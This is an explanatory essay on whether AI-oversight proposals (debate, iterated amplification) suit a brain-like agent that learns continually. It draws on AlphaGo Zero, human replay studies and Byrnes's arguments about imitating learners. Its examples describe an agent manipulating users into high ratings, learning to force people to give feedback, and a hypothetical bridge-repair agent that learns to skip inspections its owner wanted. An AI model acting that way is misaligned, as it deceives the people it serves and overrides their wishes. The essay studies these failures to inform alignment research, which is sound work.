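# Debate and iterated amplification applied to a single AI agent that learns throughout its life

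## What debate, amplification and a lifelong learning agent are

Debate and iterated amplification are proposals for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person who can consult copies of a model answers hard questions, and the next model learns to reproduce those answers. Both proposals are meant for a question-answering system that developers train in rounds, copy freely and then deploy.

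Some researchers instead expect advanced AI to be an agent that learns like an animal, by acting in the world over a long period while its weights (the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned) keep changing. Nobody has built such an agent with human-level intelligence, and few people have written about how well debate or amplification would work on one.

### Rewarding what people cannot check

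Training needs a signal that distinguishes good behaviour from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. For a game of Go, a program can calculate the score. For labelling photographs or driving a car, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour or judge it. For a task such as designing a city's transit system, no single person can understand enough of the problem to say which of two designs is better. Planners could wait to see how the city fares, but each result would take about ten years.

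The usual workaround is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to correlate with what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. An agent that optimizes hard enough for reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Debate and amplification are both attempts to get a better signal from the same limited human judgement by having AI systems help the person judging.

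### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge who reads the whole exchange picks the winner. Both agents can run on the same weights, so they are equally strong and the model in effect practises against itself. Each agent may choose any answer, including its opponent's, so the rules don't force either one to defend a falsehood. The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

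The debate takes place during training. Afterwards, a user needs only the opening answer, because training has favoured opening answers that hold up against objections. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the judge's decisions and score most of the debates.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where someone should go on vacation. The first agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The second, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob points out that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. Neither agent lists the beaches, the February weather or the merits of Hawaii. Switching to Hawaii on the second turn should lose Alice the debate, since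 Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that the path two strong opponents choose is good evidence of the result the whole tree would give.

Support for that hope comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, H can settle the problems in the class called P. With one adviser who hands over a solution to check, it can settle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody has found them. An opponent who may reply extends the reach again. A debate of two moves settles questions of the form

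∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words: on question q, does Alice have an opening x such that H rules for Alice whatever reply y Bob makes? Each further move adds another layer of "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves may itself grow polynomially with the question, then under optimal play the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists generally believe it to be far larger than NP.

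Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes, and a small example shows how a weak judge can decide a debate. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven because she counted 9 as a prime. She must then divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she gives four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob points to the upper half. Alice divides it again, with two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the first group. Two more splits narrow the dispute to the number 9. The judge only has to check a few additions and test whether 9 is prime. Since 9 is 3 × 3, Alice loses. If she had said six, Bob would have had no error to point to. Doubling the range adds only one split, so forty splits would cover more than a trillion numbers.

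The paper offers these results only as analogies. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no trained model has, and a judge who never tires or misunderstands. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) partly addresses the assumption of unlimited computing power by studying protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites a 2025 variant, prover-estimator debate, which is meant to avoid obfuscation.

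The second problem is how people judge debates, which complexity theory can't settle. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may stick to what they already believed, and that some arguments may depend on concepts the judge can't follow. If a concept has formal rules, a judge can check that each step obeys them. But people often reason with concepts they can't formalise, and Irving and colleagues concede that debates about these will be hard. This is a bigger problem for an agent whose knowledge mostly involves such concepts.

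"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, on a task far from natural language. A judge network was trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels and got 59.4 per cent right. Two players then saw the full image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images when the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4 per cent when the dishonest player could change its claim during the game. The players were not trained, and chose pixels by searching through possible moves with full access to the judge. The result therefore supports the claim that this game favours honesty under strong play, but does not show whether training would produce such play.

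### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues start with a person, H, and a model, X. H receives a question, breaks it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of X, reads the replies and composes an answer. X then trains to predict what this whole arrangement would answer, and the cycle begins again with the improved X:

next model = distil(person + copies of the current model)

The slow consultation is called amplification, and training a fast model to reproduce its results is called distillation. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the most direct version of this process, in which Amp(M) is a person answering questions with access to a model M, and M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M).

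At first X answers at random and the person does all the work. It begins by learning the simplest answers. The person can then use X for parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those questions too. As this repeats, the answers X learns from stay better than those it can give alone. The teamwork need not be efficient, since X can still learn if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one.

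Amplification handles the vacation question differently. Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations, and the person can compare any two given the relevant facts. The person cuts the list in half and asks one copy of the model for the best place in each half. Those copies can handle 512 destinations because, in an earlier round, the person had combined answers about lists of 256. The copies answer Alaska and Bali. The person asks another copy how long a passport takes, learns about the expedited service, and picks Bali. It takes ten halvings to get from the full list to single destinations, whereas in the debate Bob could name the better place straight away. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate, because it can work even where a person could not think of the right subquestion. In amplification, however, each copy answers its subquestion independently and has no position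 to defend.

If the loop ran forever and every imitation were perfect, the result would be a machine that answers as a person would if that person could consult the same machine. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". One can picture it as a tree in which a person at the top asks questions of people below, who ask others in turn. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the top holds 2,047 people. Christiano meant HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement. He did not know whether practical systems built this way would be as capable as the models inside them, or whether they would keep reflecting the person's judgement. The tree also presupposes factored cognition, which means solving a problem by splitting it into small tasks for separate workers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats factored cognition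 as closely related to debate too.

The 2018 experiments used five artificial tasks. In one, the model saw a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items and had to say where an item ends up after as many as 63 repetitions. Sixteen repetitions are eight repetitions done twice, so a model that has mastered eight can help produce correct answers for sixteen. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries about how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. The experiments show that the loop can be stable without any outside measure of success. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up messy real problems.

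The tree of subquestions serves only to generate training data, and the distilled model may instead solve the problem with rules of thumb that treat it as a whole. Distillation can thus turn explicit reasoning into something closer to tacit knowledge (knowledge that shows in what someone can do but that they cannot fully put into words). This matters for an agent with unspoken skills because neither amplification nor distillation turns tacit knowledge back into explicit reasoning.

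In theory, debate and amplification are much the same. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and they point out that long adversarial games and deep recursion are two ways of defining PSPACE. The feedback is different, because a debate produces one decision about a whole game while amplification gives the model a target at each step. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to copy the amplified answers, but they suspect that in many important uses developers would instead turn those answers into a reward for the model to maximise.

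### A brain-like agent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has described the other kind of system in the most detail. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), which he heavily revised in January 2026, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the learning principles of the human brain. He argues that the brain runs some "yet-to-be-invented variation on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning". In reinforcement learning, a system learns from reward by trial and error. In the model-based kind, it also predicts what its possible actions would lead to and uses those predictions to choose an action.

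Such an agent has a world model, which learns from scratch to predict what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions. It also has a reward function, which scores what happens to the agent. Byrnes places the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In an AGI, programmers could write whatever reward function they chose into the source code, and he regards what to write there as an unsolved problem. Finally, the agent has a value function, which is its learned estimate of future reward.

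Planning uses the world model, the value function and the reward function together. In Byrnes's example, a man who feels cold downstairs thinks of going up to fetch a sweater. The world model produces this idea along with its expected consequences. The value function, drawing on earlier experience of sweaters, rates the idea well, so it persists and he climbs the stairs, although nothing pleasant happens for thirty seconds. If the rating had been poor, the idea would have faded and another would have replaced it. Once the sweater is on, the reward function registers the warmth, and the value function adjusts accordingly.

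The standard rule for that adjustment is the temporal-difference update:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received between them. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The error δ measures how much better or worse things went than estimated, and the agent adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

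Suppose that warmth brings a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, the agent moves its estimates by half of each error, and all values start at zero. On the first trip, the step from the foot of the stairs to the landing brings no reward and the landing's value is still zero, so δ = 0. The step from the landing to wearing the sweater, which ends the trip, gives δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of the landing rises to 5. On the second trip, the first step gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the value of the foot of the stairs rises to 2.25. After many trips, the landing settles at 10 and the foot of the stairs at 9, and every error is zero. The agent now values climbing the stairs, although the climb itself never brought a reward.

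Byrnes's own version is more complicated. If value spread backwards one moment at a time, a person would need millions of holidays before learning to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes argues that an idea such as "I'm getting my sweater" is present at both the start and the end of the trip to get it, so the idea can gain value after a single success. He also holds that reward in the brain depends partly on what the animal is thinking, whereas in textbook rules it depends only on situations and actions.

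All of this learning continues throughout the agent's life. Developers normally set the weights of a chatbot's language model during training, and later conversations change only temporary activity inside the network. Byrnes's agent learns by the same process in training and in use. If it notices at work that two of its beliefs conflict, it revises its world model, as it would have in the laboratory, and builds on the revision from then on. It is a lifelong learner in the sense that its whole lifetime is a single training run. Byrnes considers this continual learning essential to the agent's abilities but bad for safety, because an agent that is sincerely trying to help today may have other aims in six months.

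Inspecting the agent's world model would not easily settle the matter. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the revision, Byrnes compares parts of such a model to the thousands of hard-to-describe habits of a charismatic salesperson. Even if researchers could decipher one entry given enough time, there would be millions of entries, and they would keep changing while the agent ran. He expects superintelligent AI of this type in 5 to 25 years, but says it might take more or less time.

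### What the two schemes take for granted

Debate and iterated amplification both rely on features of ordinary machine learning that their designers had little reason to question. A lifelong learner has only some of these features.

| Assumption | Does a lifelong learner meet it? |
|---|---|
| The policy (the model's way of responding) stays fixed between training rounds | No, unless someone switches its learning off |
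| Each question stands alone | Only in part |
| Training begins from a pretrained model | No, it learns from scratch |
| Copies are cheap | Yes |

Amplification allows the model to change during training, provided that it changes slowly compared with the consultations that depend on it and that developers control the training. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the model X trained continuously while new answers came in. To keep the process stable, they consulted an average of X over roughly its last 1,000 batches of training. Hubinger's version adds a check of the model M by its amplified version, Amp(M), whenever M changes. That check would never be finished for an agent that every experience changes.

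Both designs treat each question as standalone. The amplification experiments kept questions in the same batch from influencing one another. Irving and colleagues treat every debate as an independent game, with one debate per action for a system that acts in the world, and argue that memories of past debates would not alter optimal play. A lifelong learner could also be asked a single question, but its answer would draw on months of experience that the question does not contain, and taking part in the debate would change the agent.

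Starting from a pretrained model came later. X began at random in 2018, and Irving and colleagues imagined debaters that did the same. For realistic versions, Christiano and colleagues thought that imitating the person might require a high-quality language model, and Irving and colleagues put off debate in natural language because the dialogue systems of the time were too weak. Current language models have the needed language ability because they learn from human text before any debate begins. A brain-like agent, by contrast, would have its reward function at work from the beginning. It seems to follow, though no one has been able to test this, that reward would already have shaped the agent's goals by the time it could argue about anything difficult.

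Copying is where the comparison is easiest to get wrong. A brain-like AGI would be software, so whoever held the files could duplicate it. Byrnes expects its makers to do so, much as if someone could raise one person to skilled adulthood and then make a thousand duplicates for a thousand jobs. Each duplicate would need some training for its new job, but not a second childhood. Amplification could therefore have its assistants, and a fork (a copy made at one moment, which then learns separately) could debate the original. The difference is that the agent's skill built up over one long history that no other system has lived through. A copy shares that history only up to the moment it was made, and the person who splits up the questions or judges the debate has no first-hand knowledge of it.

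## AlphaGo Zero: amplification and distillation inside one learner

A system can also amplify and distil its own judgement, without a person to split up questions for it. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the board game Go. DeepMind announced it on 18 October 2017, and the next day Christiano called it a "proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy" in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.

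*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned without any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games and had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

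### One move through the loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and produces a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a forecast v of the result, where +1 means a win for the player to move and −1 a loss. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. In training, each search consisted of 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds.

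A simulation works its way down the tree by choosing, at each position, the move with the highest score Q + U. Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that went through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried:

U = k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search includes this forecast in the average for each move along the path.

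Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, and the network at first gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10. With k set to 1, the search might stand like this after eleven simulations:

| Move | P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

C now scores slightly higher than the other moves, so the twelfth simulation tries it. The network evaluates the board after C and forecasts 0.50 for the player who made the move, far better than after A. C's score jumps to 0.67, and the search keeps returning to it. If these averages stay the same as the search goes deeper, C ends with about 1,518 of the 1,600 visits, A with 59 and B with 23. The shares of visits form a new list of probabilities, π, in which C has 0.95. The network's initial estimate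 of C, based only on the current board, was wrong, but its forecast one move later was enough to correct it.

Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1. The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.1 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. In the example it is 2.22, and it would fall to 0.23 if the network produced the search's probabilities by itself. The last term, with c = 0.0001, keeps the weights small so that the network does not just memorise its games.

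One update barely changes the probability of C, because the network uses the same weights for every other position. But after many games in which the search favors moves like C, the network might give such a move a probability of 0.60 before any search. The next search can then use more of its simulations to explore what happens after C. In Christiano's terms, the search is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step.

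*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which appeared five months before DeepMind's announcement, describes the same arrangement under the name Expert Iteration. Tree search makes the plans, a neural network generalises them, and the improved network guides the next search. Christiano and colleagues compare this to value updates in ordinary reinforcement learning. Each temporal-difference update also looks one step ahead to improve a stored estimate, so it seems fair to regard it as a very small round of amplification and distillation. If so, any agent with a learned value function already has the basic mechanism.

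AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard that an animal lacks. The best network so far generated the training games, 25,000 at a time. After every 1,000 training steps the program saved a new version, which took over only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best. This prevented a version that had become worse from generating the next round of games. Developers of a brain-like AGI could save and compare versions too, but a game of Go has a clear winner, and most of what such an agent does would have no equivalent test.

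### How much the network absorbs

Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for 40 days and measured its strength with and without search. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. With five seconds of search per move, the program was rated 5,185. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. This 2,130-point difference makes a win for the network alone extremely unlikely. *The unreasonable feasibility of playing chess*, a blog post, describes it as a drop of about 40 per cent, but a reader pointed out that Elo has no true zero, so only differences between ratings are meaningful.

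Even so, 3,055 is a high rating. The network reached it without looking ahead, and it is only 89 points below the 3,144 that AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, reached with search. Eric Jang, a specialist in neural networks for robotics, says in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that he has always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network can absorb such a deep search.

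Distillation therefore transferred a great deal of skill but did not replace the search. Further training might not close the gap, because it could settle at a point where another round of search and learning returns the same network, even though search still improves on that network's moves. A lifelong learner would probably also develop good habits that do not replace planning.

The network's preferred corner sequences also changed during training, as later searches replaced what it had learned from earlier ones. Ten hours in, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak sequence. At 47 hours it most often played one that is common among human professionals, and it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

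### Planning, replay and habit

In a brain-like agent, the obvious counterpart of the search is deliberate planning. Its results could become lasting skill in several ways. Someone who has just moved house has to work out the way to the station, but after a month walks there without thinking. An agent can also learn from outcomes it only imagines. Suppose it knows that the left-hand corridor leads to the kitchen, and then finds food in the kitchen after entering by another door. By going over the corridor in memory, it can raise the value of turning left before it next walks that way. The Dyna family of reinforcement learning algorithms works like this, replaying stored experience while the agent is not acting.

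Brains replay experience too. In both awake and sleeping rodents, cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, repeat the patterns they produced when the animal moved along a familiar path. This replay may help consolidate memories, but the comparison with AlphaGo Zero holds only if it also changes what the animal will choose.

Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, tested this in 24 people using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Participants played a thief looking for money. From a first room, they could go left or right into one of two further rooms, each with two cash registers. After learning where the most money was, they visited only the two further rooms for a while. In half of the rounds, the amounts there changed so that the other direction became the better choice in the first room.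 Participants then returned to the first room and chose again, without being told the results.

To choose well, participants had to combine two things they had learned at different times. The researchers looked for signs of this during three 30-second rests. The first room always had a different kind of picture from the others (a face if they had scenes, or a scene if they had faces), so a classifier could detect when brain activity resembled that kind of picture. In rounds where the amounts had changed, participants who showed more of this activity during the rests were more likely to switch to the better choice, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with −0.13 in the control rounds. But this is a correlation across only 24 people, and the classifier could detect only a category of picture, not a sequence of steps. The difference between the two kinds of round was also no longer clear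 when the researchers analysed rounds with steady and variable payments separately.

Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020), in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, addressed the question of habit more directly. They recorded 40 people with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields fast enough to show the order in which the brain represents things. Participants collected points by moving among eight pictures on a hidden grid. The researchers later changed how many points the pictures were worth, and then swapped some of the pictures. Some participants adapted at once, while others' performance fell to chance.

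The flexible participants replayed moves mostly during the task, after a surprising result, and were less likely to repeat moves they had replayed strongly. The less flexible ones replayed their usual moves during two-minute rests. Eldar and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that replay at rest stores a policy, a record of what to do in each situation. In one rest, after participants had learned the new points but before they had played for them, their brain activity also represented the moves they later chose. This is the closest either study comes to distillation, since participants seem to have used a model of the grid to prepare moves they had not yet tried under the new points. But there was no sign that replay at rest helped them win more.

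Replay at rest was associated with changing one's mind in the first study and with inflexibility in the second. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such apparent conflicts arise because a stored policy can work after a change that people have several minutes to absorb, but not when demands vary from one trial to the next, as they did in the second task.

Neither team interfered with replay to see whether choices would change, or followed people over weeks of practice. They also didn't show that a stored result makes the next round of planning reach further, which is what makes AlphaGo Zero's loop powerful. The studies make it plausible that the brain sometimes turns planning into stored policy, but they provide little evidence about whether it repeats the process as AlphaGo Zero does. Claims about where in the brain this happens have even weaker support. *The unreasonable feasibility of playing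 chess* assigns the network's role to the cortex and the search's to the cerebellum, but a reader objected that following a line of play also seems to need the cortex. This uncertainty matters less for Byrnes's agent. His design includes planning and a value function that learns, so the agent, if built, would have the loop whether or not the brain does.

### Where the person comes in

All of this concerns skill, but Christiano also wanted amplification to pass on a person's intentions. Christiano and colleagues argue that a person must be involved because nothing outside the process defines a good answer. The person defines it through how they choose subquestions and combine the replies, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts.

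The person doesn't have to be present each time, because a second model, H′, can take their place in producing training data. Christiano and colleagues record how the person handles a sample of questions and train H′ to predict those decisions. The assistants' replies change as they improve, so H′ needs new examples of how the person would use them. The main model still learns only from answers produced the way the person would produce them, or the way H′ predicts they would.

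AlphaGo Zero did not need anyone in that position. Its programmers supplied the rules of Go, which the search used to work out each imagined position and to score any game it followed to the end. Training then ran without human intervention. Commenting on Christiano's 2019 repost of his essay, Charlie Steiner observed that somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps the network from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, had to learn its games' rules for itself, but its score still came from the games.

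Human judgement was not the best guide to winning. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. In Go, this departure from human play is purely an advantage. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, argues that the comparison with amplification therefore hides the important distinction between whether a system is capable and whether it is pursuing the right goal. People measure a Go program's success on one scale, so they never have to consider the two separately.

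Christiano recognized this danger in the 2017 essay. He wrote that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned with what people want, but he thought that letting a system "think longer" might, if it started out close enough to wanting the right things. This is the best argument that a lifelong learner could oversee itself, since it would amplify its own judgement by thinking longer. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes gives a reason why an agent with good values might keep them. Someone who loves the moon would not choose to be deceived into thinking a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because he judges that plan by his current values. An agent that cared about people would likewise reject a plan to stop caring.

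However, the agent does not fully control what it will value next. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a separate learning process that keeps adjusting an agent's desires whenever reward differs from what the agent expected. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) explains that this tends to make the agent's motivations fit the reward function so closely that they fit its mistakes too. If the reward depends on human feedback, the agent may learn to want the feedback even when it has to force people to give it.

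Suppose an agent manages bridge repairs and earns reward when a job finishes early. It considers skipping an inspection, predicts that this will save a week, and tries it. The bridge stays up. The agent expected a reward of 5 and receives 6, so the error is +1 and the value of skipping inspections rises. After a few more jobs, the agent skips them without thinking about it. If a bridge had collapsed and the reward function had registered the collapse, a large negative error would have corrected the habit. But the owner wanted the inspections done, and the agent can learn this from prediction errors only if the reward function responds to the owner's wishes.

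People do learn from each other's wishes, and Byrnes's theory of the brain offers an explanation. An essay in the magazine Asterisk illustrates it with a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The older parts of the brain that supply the bad feeling have no concept of a colleague. On Byrnes's account, other circuits learn to connect such concepts to innate social reactions, so that another person's opinion can act as a reward or a punishment. An artificial agent with similar reactions would have something closer to a built-in overseer. However, the essay cautions that the theory is "far from validated in its details". Caring about a person's opinion is also a weaker safeguard than having that person put the answer together, and people learn to hide what they are ashamed of.

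Developers could try to bring a person back into the process, but not at every step. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run involved nearly a billion searches, if its games averaged 200 moves. A model like H′ could take over most of the checking, as it does in amplification, but H′ learns from questions and answers that a person can read, and a person cannot read the entries in a lifelong learner's world model. Such an agent therefore has a good counterpart to the part of Christiano's scheme that makes a system more skilled, but not to the part that keeps a person's judgement in the process. Developers would have to supply that judgement through the reward function or through outside checks.

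## Training a student to imitate a lifelong learner

AlphaGo Zero distilled its search into its own network, but distillation more often means training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Iterated amplification needs a student because its teacher includes a person, and a person cannot be copied. When the teacher is a lifelong learner, it matters exactly what the student reproduces.

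Byrnes gives an example from chess. Suppose AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, has reached an Elo rating of 2,500 by playing against itself, and further self-play would take it to 3,500. Its developers could copy the weights. If they also copied the training program, the copy could reach 3,500 as the original would.

They could instead train a new network to predict the moves that AlphaZero makes at a rating of 2,500. Byrnes considers this easy, but the new network would play at about 2,500 and stay there. Or they could try to imitate the learning itself by training a network on how AlphaZero's play changed as it rose from 0 to 2,500, then freezing the network's weights and letting it continue the sequence without any self-play. If the network had learned how AlphaZero improves, its play should then climb to 3,500, but Byrnes feels very strongly that this would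 not happen.

### Why a frozen student falls behind

In March 2026 Byrnes made the general argument that "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn". The teacher in his main example is a deep Q-network, a kind of program that learned Atari games by trial and error in 2013. It starts the game Breakout with random moves and improves over a million iterations. The student is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It sees the whole history and learns to predict the teacher's next move. Developers then freeze the student's weights and let it play ten million more moves. The teacher would have kept finding better strategies in that time, but Byrnes expects that the student would not.

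Byrnes's reason is that the teacher improves by changing its weights, which the student cannot do. While the student plays, only its activations change, which are the temporary numbers a network computes from its current input. The student would have to use them to work out what millions of weight updates would have done to a different network. He argues that the only practical way to find out is to carry out the updates, which means running the teacher's learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

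He doesn't claim that this is impossible in principle. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable program, would eventually find the teacher's learning algorithm and continue running it, but no real computer can perform Solomonoff induction. Training a transformer can only find the closest match among the functions a transformer can compute.

One of those limits is depth. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each using the results of the one below. A commenter on Byrnes's post put the limit at roughly one step of gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) per layer, however long the input. Many steps in learning depend on earlier ones. In the sweater example, the foot of the stairs could gain value only after the landing had. By that estimate, a network with 100 layers can take about 100 such steps before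 it must choose a move, while the teacher takes a million. Some calculations have shortcuts, like the doubling that solved the reshuffling task, but no such shortcut is known for training a deep network.

Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a small number of weight updates in its activations, and so perhaps whatever a person can learn in a minute. He also thinks language models are good at imitating a hypothetical person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory. But he thinks they can't imitate the learning that happens during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years building a new field.

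Some researchers have tried to train students of this kind, and a commenter cited a graph in which one student's scores rose much faster than its teacher's. Byrnes objected that the graph covered only 31 of the teacher's episodes, whereas the student had probably trained on later and better play. He compared the student to someone who watches a friend take an hour and twenty attempts to beat a video game boss, then beats it on the second try. The watcher has learned how to beat that boss, which is different from learning how to learn. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph. A fair test would end the training data well before the teacher reached its best play, then check whether the student went further. Byrnes found no such result in the three papers he had read.

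Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The training covered 50 rounds, and the network was still learning successfully at round 100. This goes beyond the training data, but the method only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which fit easily in activations, unlike the weights of a deep Q-network.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

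The argument relies on the claim that reading can't substitute for changes to a model's weights, which Byrnes illustrates with a thought experiment. In it, developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that builds on it from the training data, then train a language model from scratch. They put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window, the text it can consult while answering. The model must then answer hard questions that the books don't cover and develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail, but nobody has tried the experiment.

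The difficulty is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only stretches or shrinks:

Av = λv

Here λ is the factor by which A stretches v. If A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then multiplying it by v = (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so v is an eigenvector with λ = 3. Anyone who can multiply a matrix by a vector can check this in a few seconds. Someone who has never heard of a matrix first has to learn what one is, then how the multiplication works, and then what is special about v.

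A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass through the layers. Byrnes argues that the model would have to go from not recognizing the textbook's symbols to understanding eigenvectors within a single pass. It would start the next token with the same weights, so it would understand the textbook no better than before.

A human student would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read. A sentence that meant nothing to her at first would later make sense and help her understand the next one. Byrnes adds that sending her notes back to her earlier self wouldn't save much time, because her earlier self would still have to learn the ideas behind them. For the same reason, he doesn't expect the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent matrices in the nineteenth century, to help the model.

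The experiment would be hard to run well. Physics, statistics and computing all use linear algebra, so removing everything that depends on it would remove much of modern science. If the model failed, it might be because it was less capable in general, so researchers would need to compare it with a model that had lost a similar amount of unrelated material.

### Notes and stored activations

The most developed reply is that a model can write notes to itself. Suppose its upper layers work out that a matrix is a rule for moving points around. If the model writes this down, the next pass can read it in at the bottom layer and build on it. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of notes, the model can take up to a million steps in sequence, but anything it passes forward through the notes has to be put into words.

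Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more textbook material. The textbooks presumably already explain that a matrix can be seen as a transformation, and the model reads its notes with the same weights it uses to read the books. If no text could explain eigenvectors to it in one pass, its own notes couldn't either.

The commenter who had proposed the notes then pointed to stored activations. A transformer keeps some of the intermediate results it has computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so that later tokens can look them up. By the end of a good explanation, the cache might hold a rich representation of "matrix" that works much like knowledge in the weights. But lower layers can't look up results from higher ones. For example, layer 4 can't use what layer 7 computed for an earlier token unless the model has written it out as text. The commenter accepted this but thought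 models might manage anyway.

How well notes work may depend heavily on how many levels of new concepts there are. A note can define an eigenvector in familiar terms, as an arrow that a certain rule lengthens or shortens without turning. But if each new concept relies on two from the level below, spelling out a concept ten levels up would take 1,024 familiar terms. Notes could therefore work well for a few new ideas and fail for a whole field. A lifelong learner avoids this problem by storing each concept in its weights before moving on to the next.

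Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write better notes. If its reward depended on a long task, training would favour notes that helped later, such as analogies suited to its own early layers, or several explanations of one idea in case the first didn't work. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. He also argued that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs. Byrnes extends his own argument to reinforcement learning, since a model trained to learn from its context still couldn't update its weights once they were frozen.

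### Writing experience into the weights

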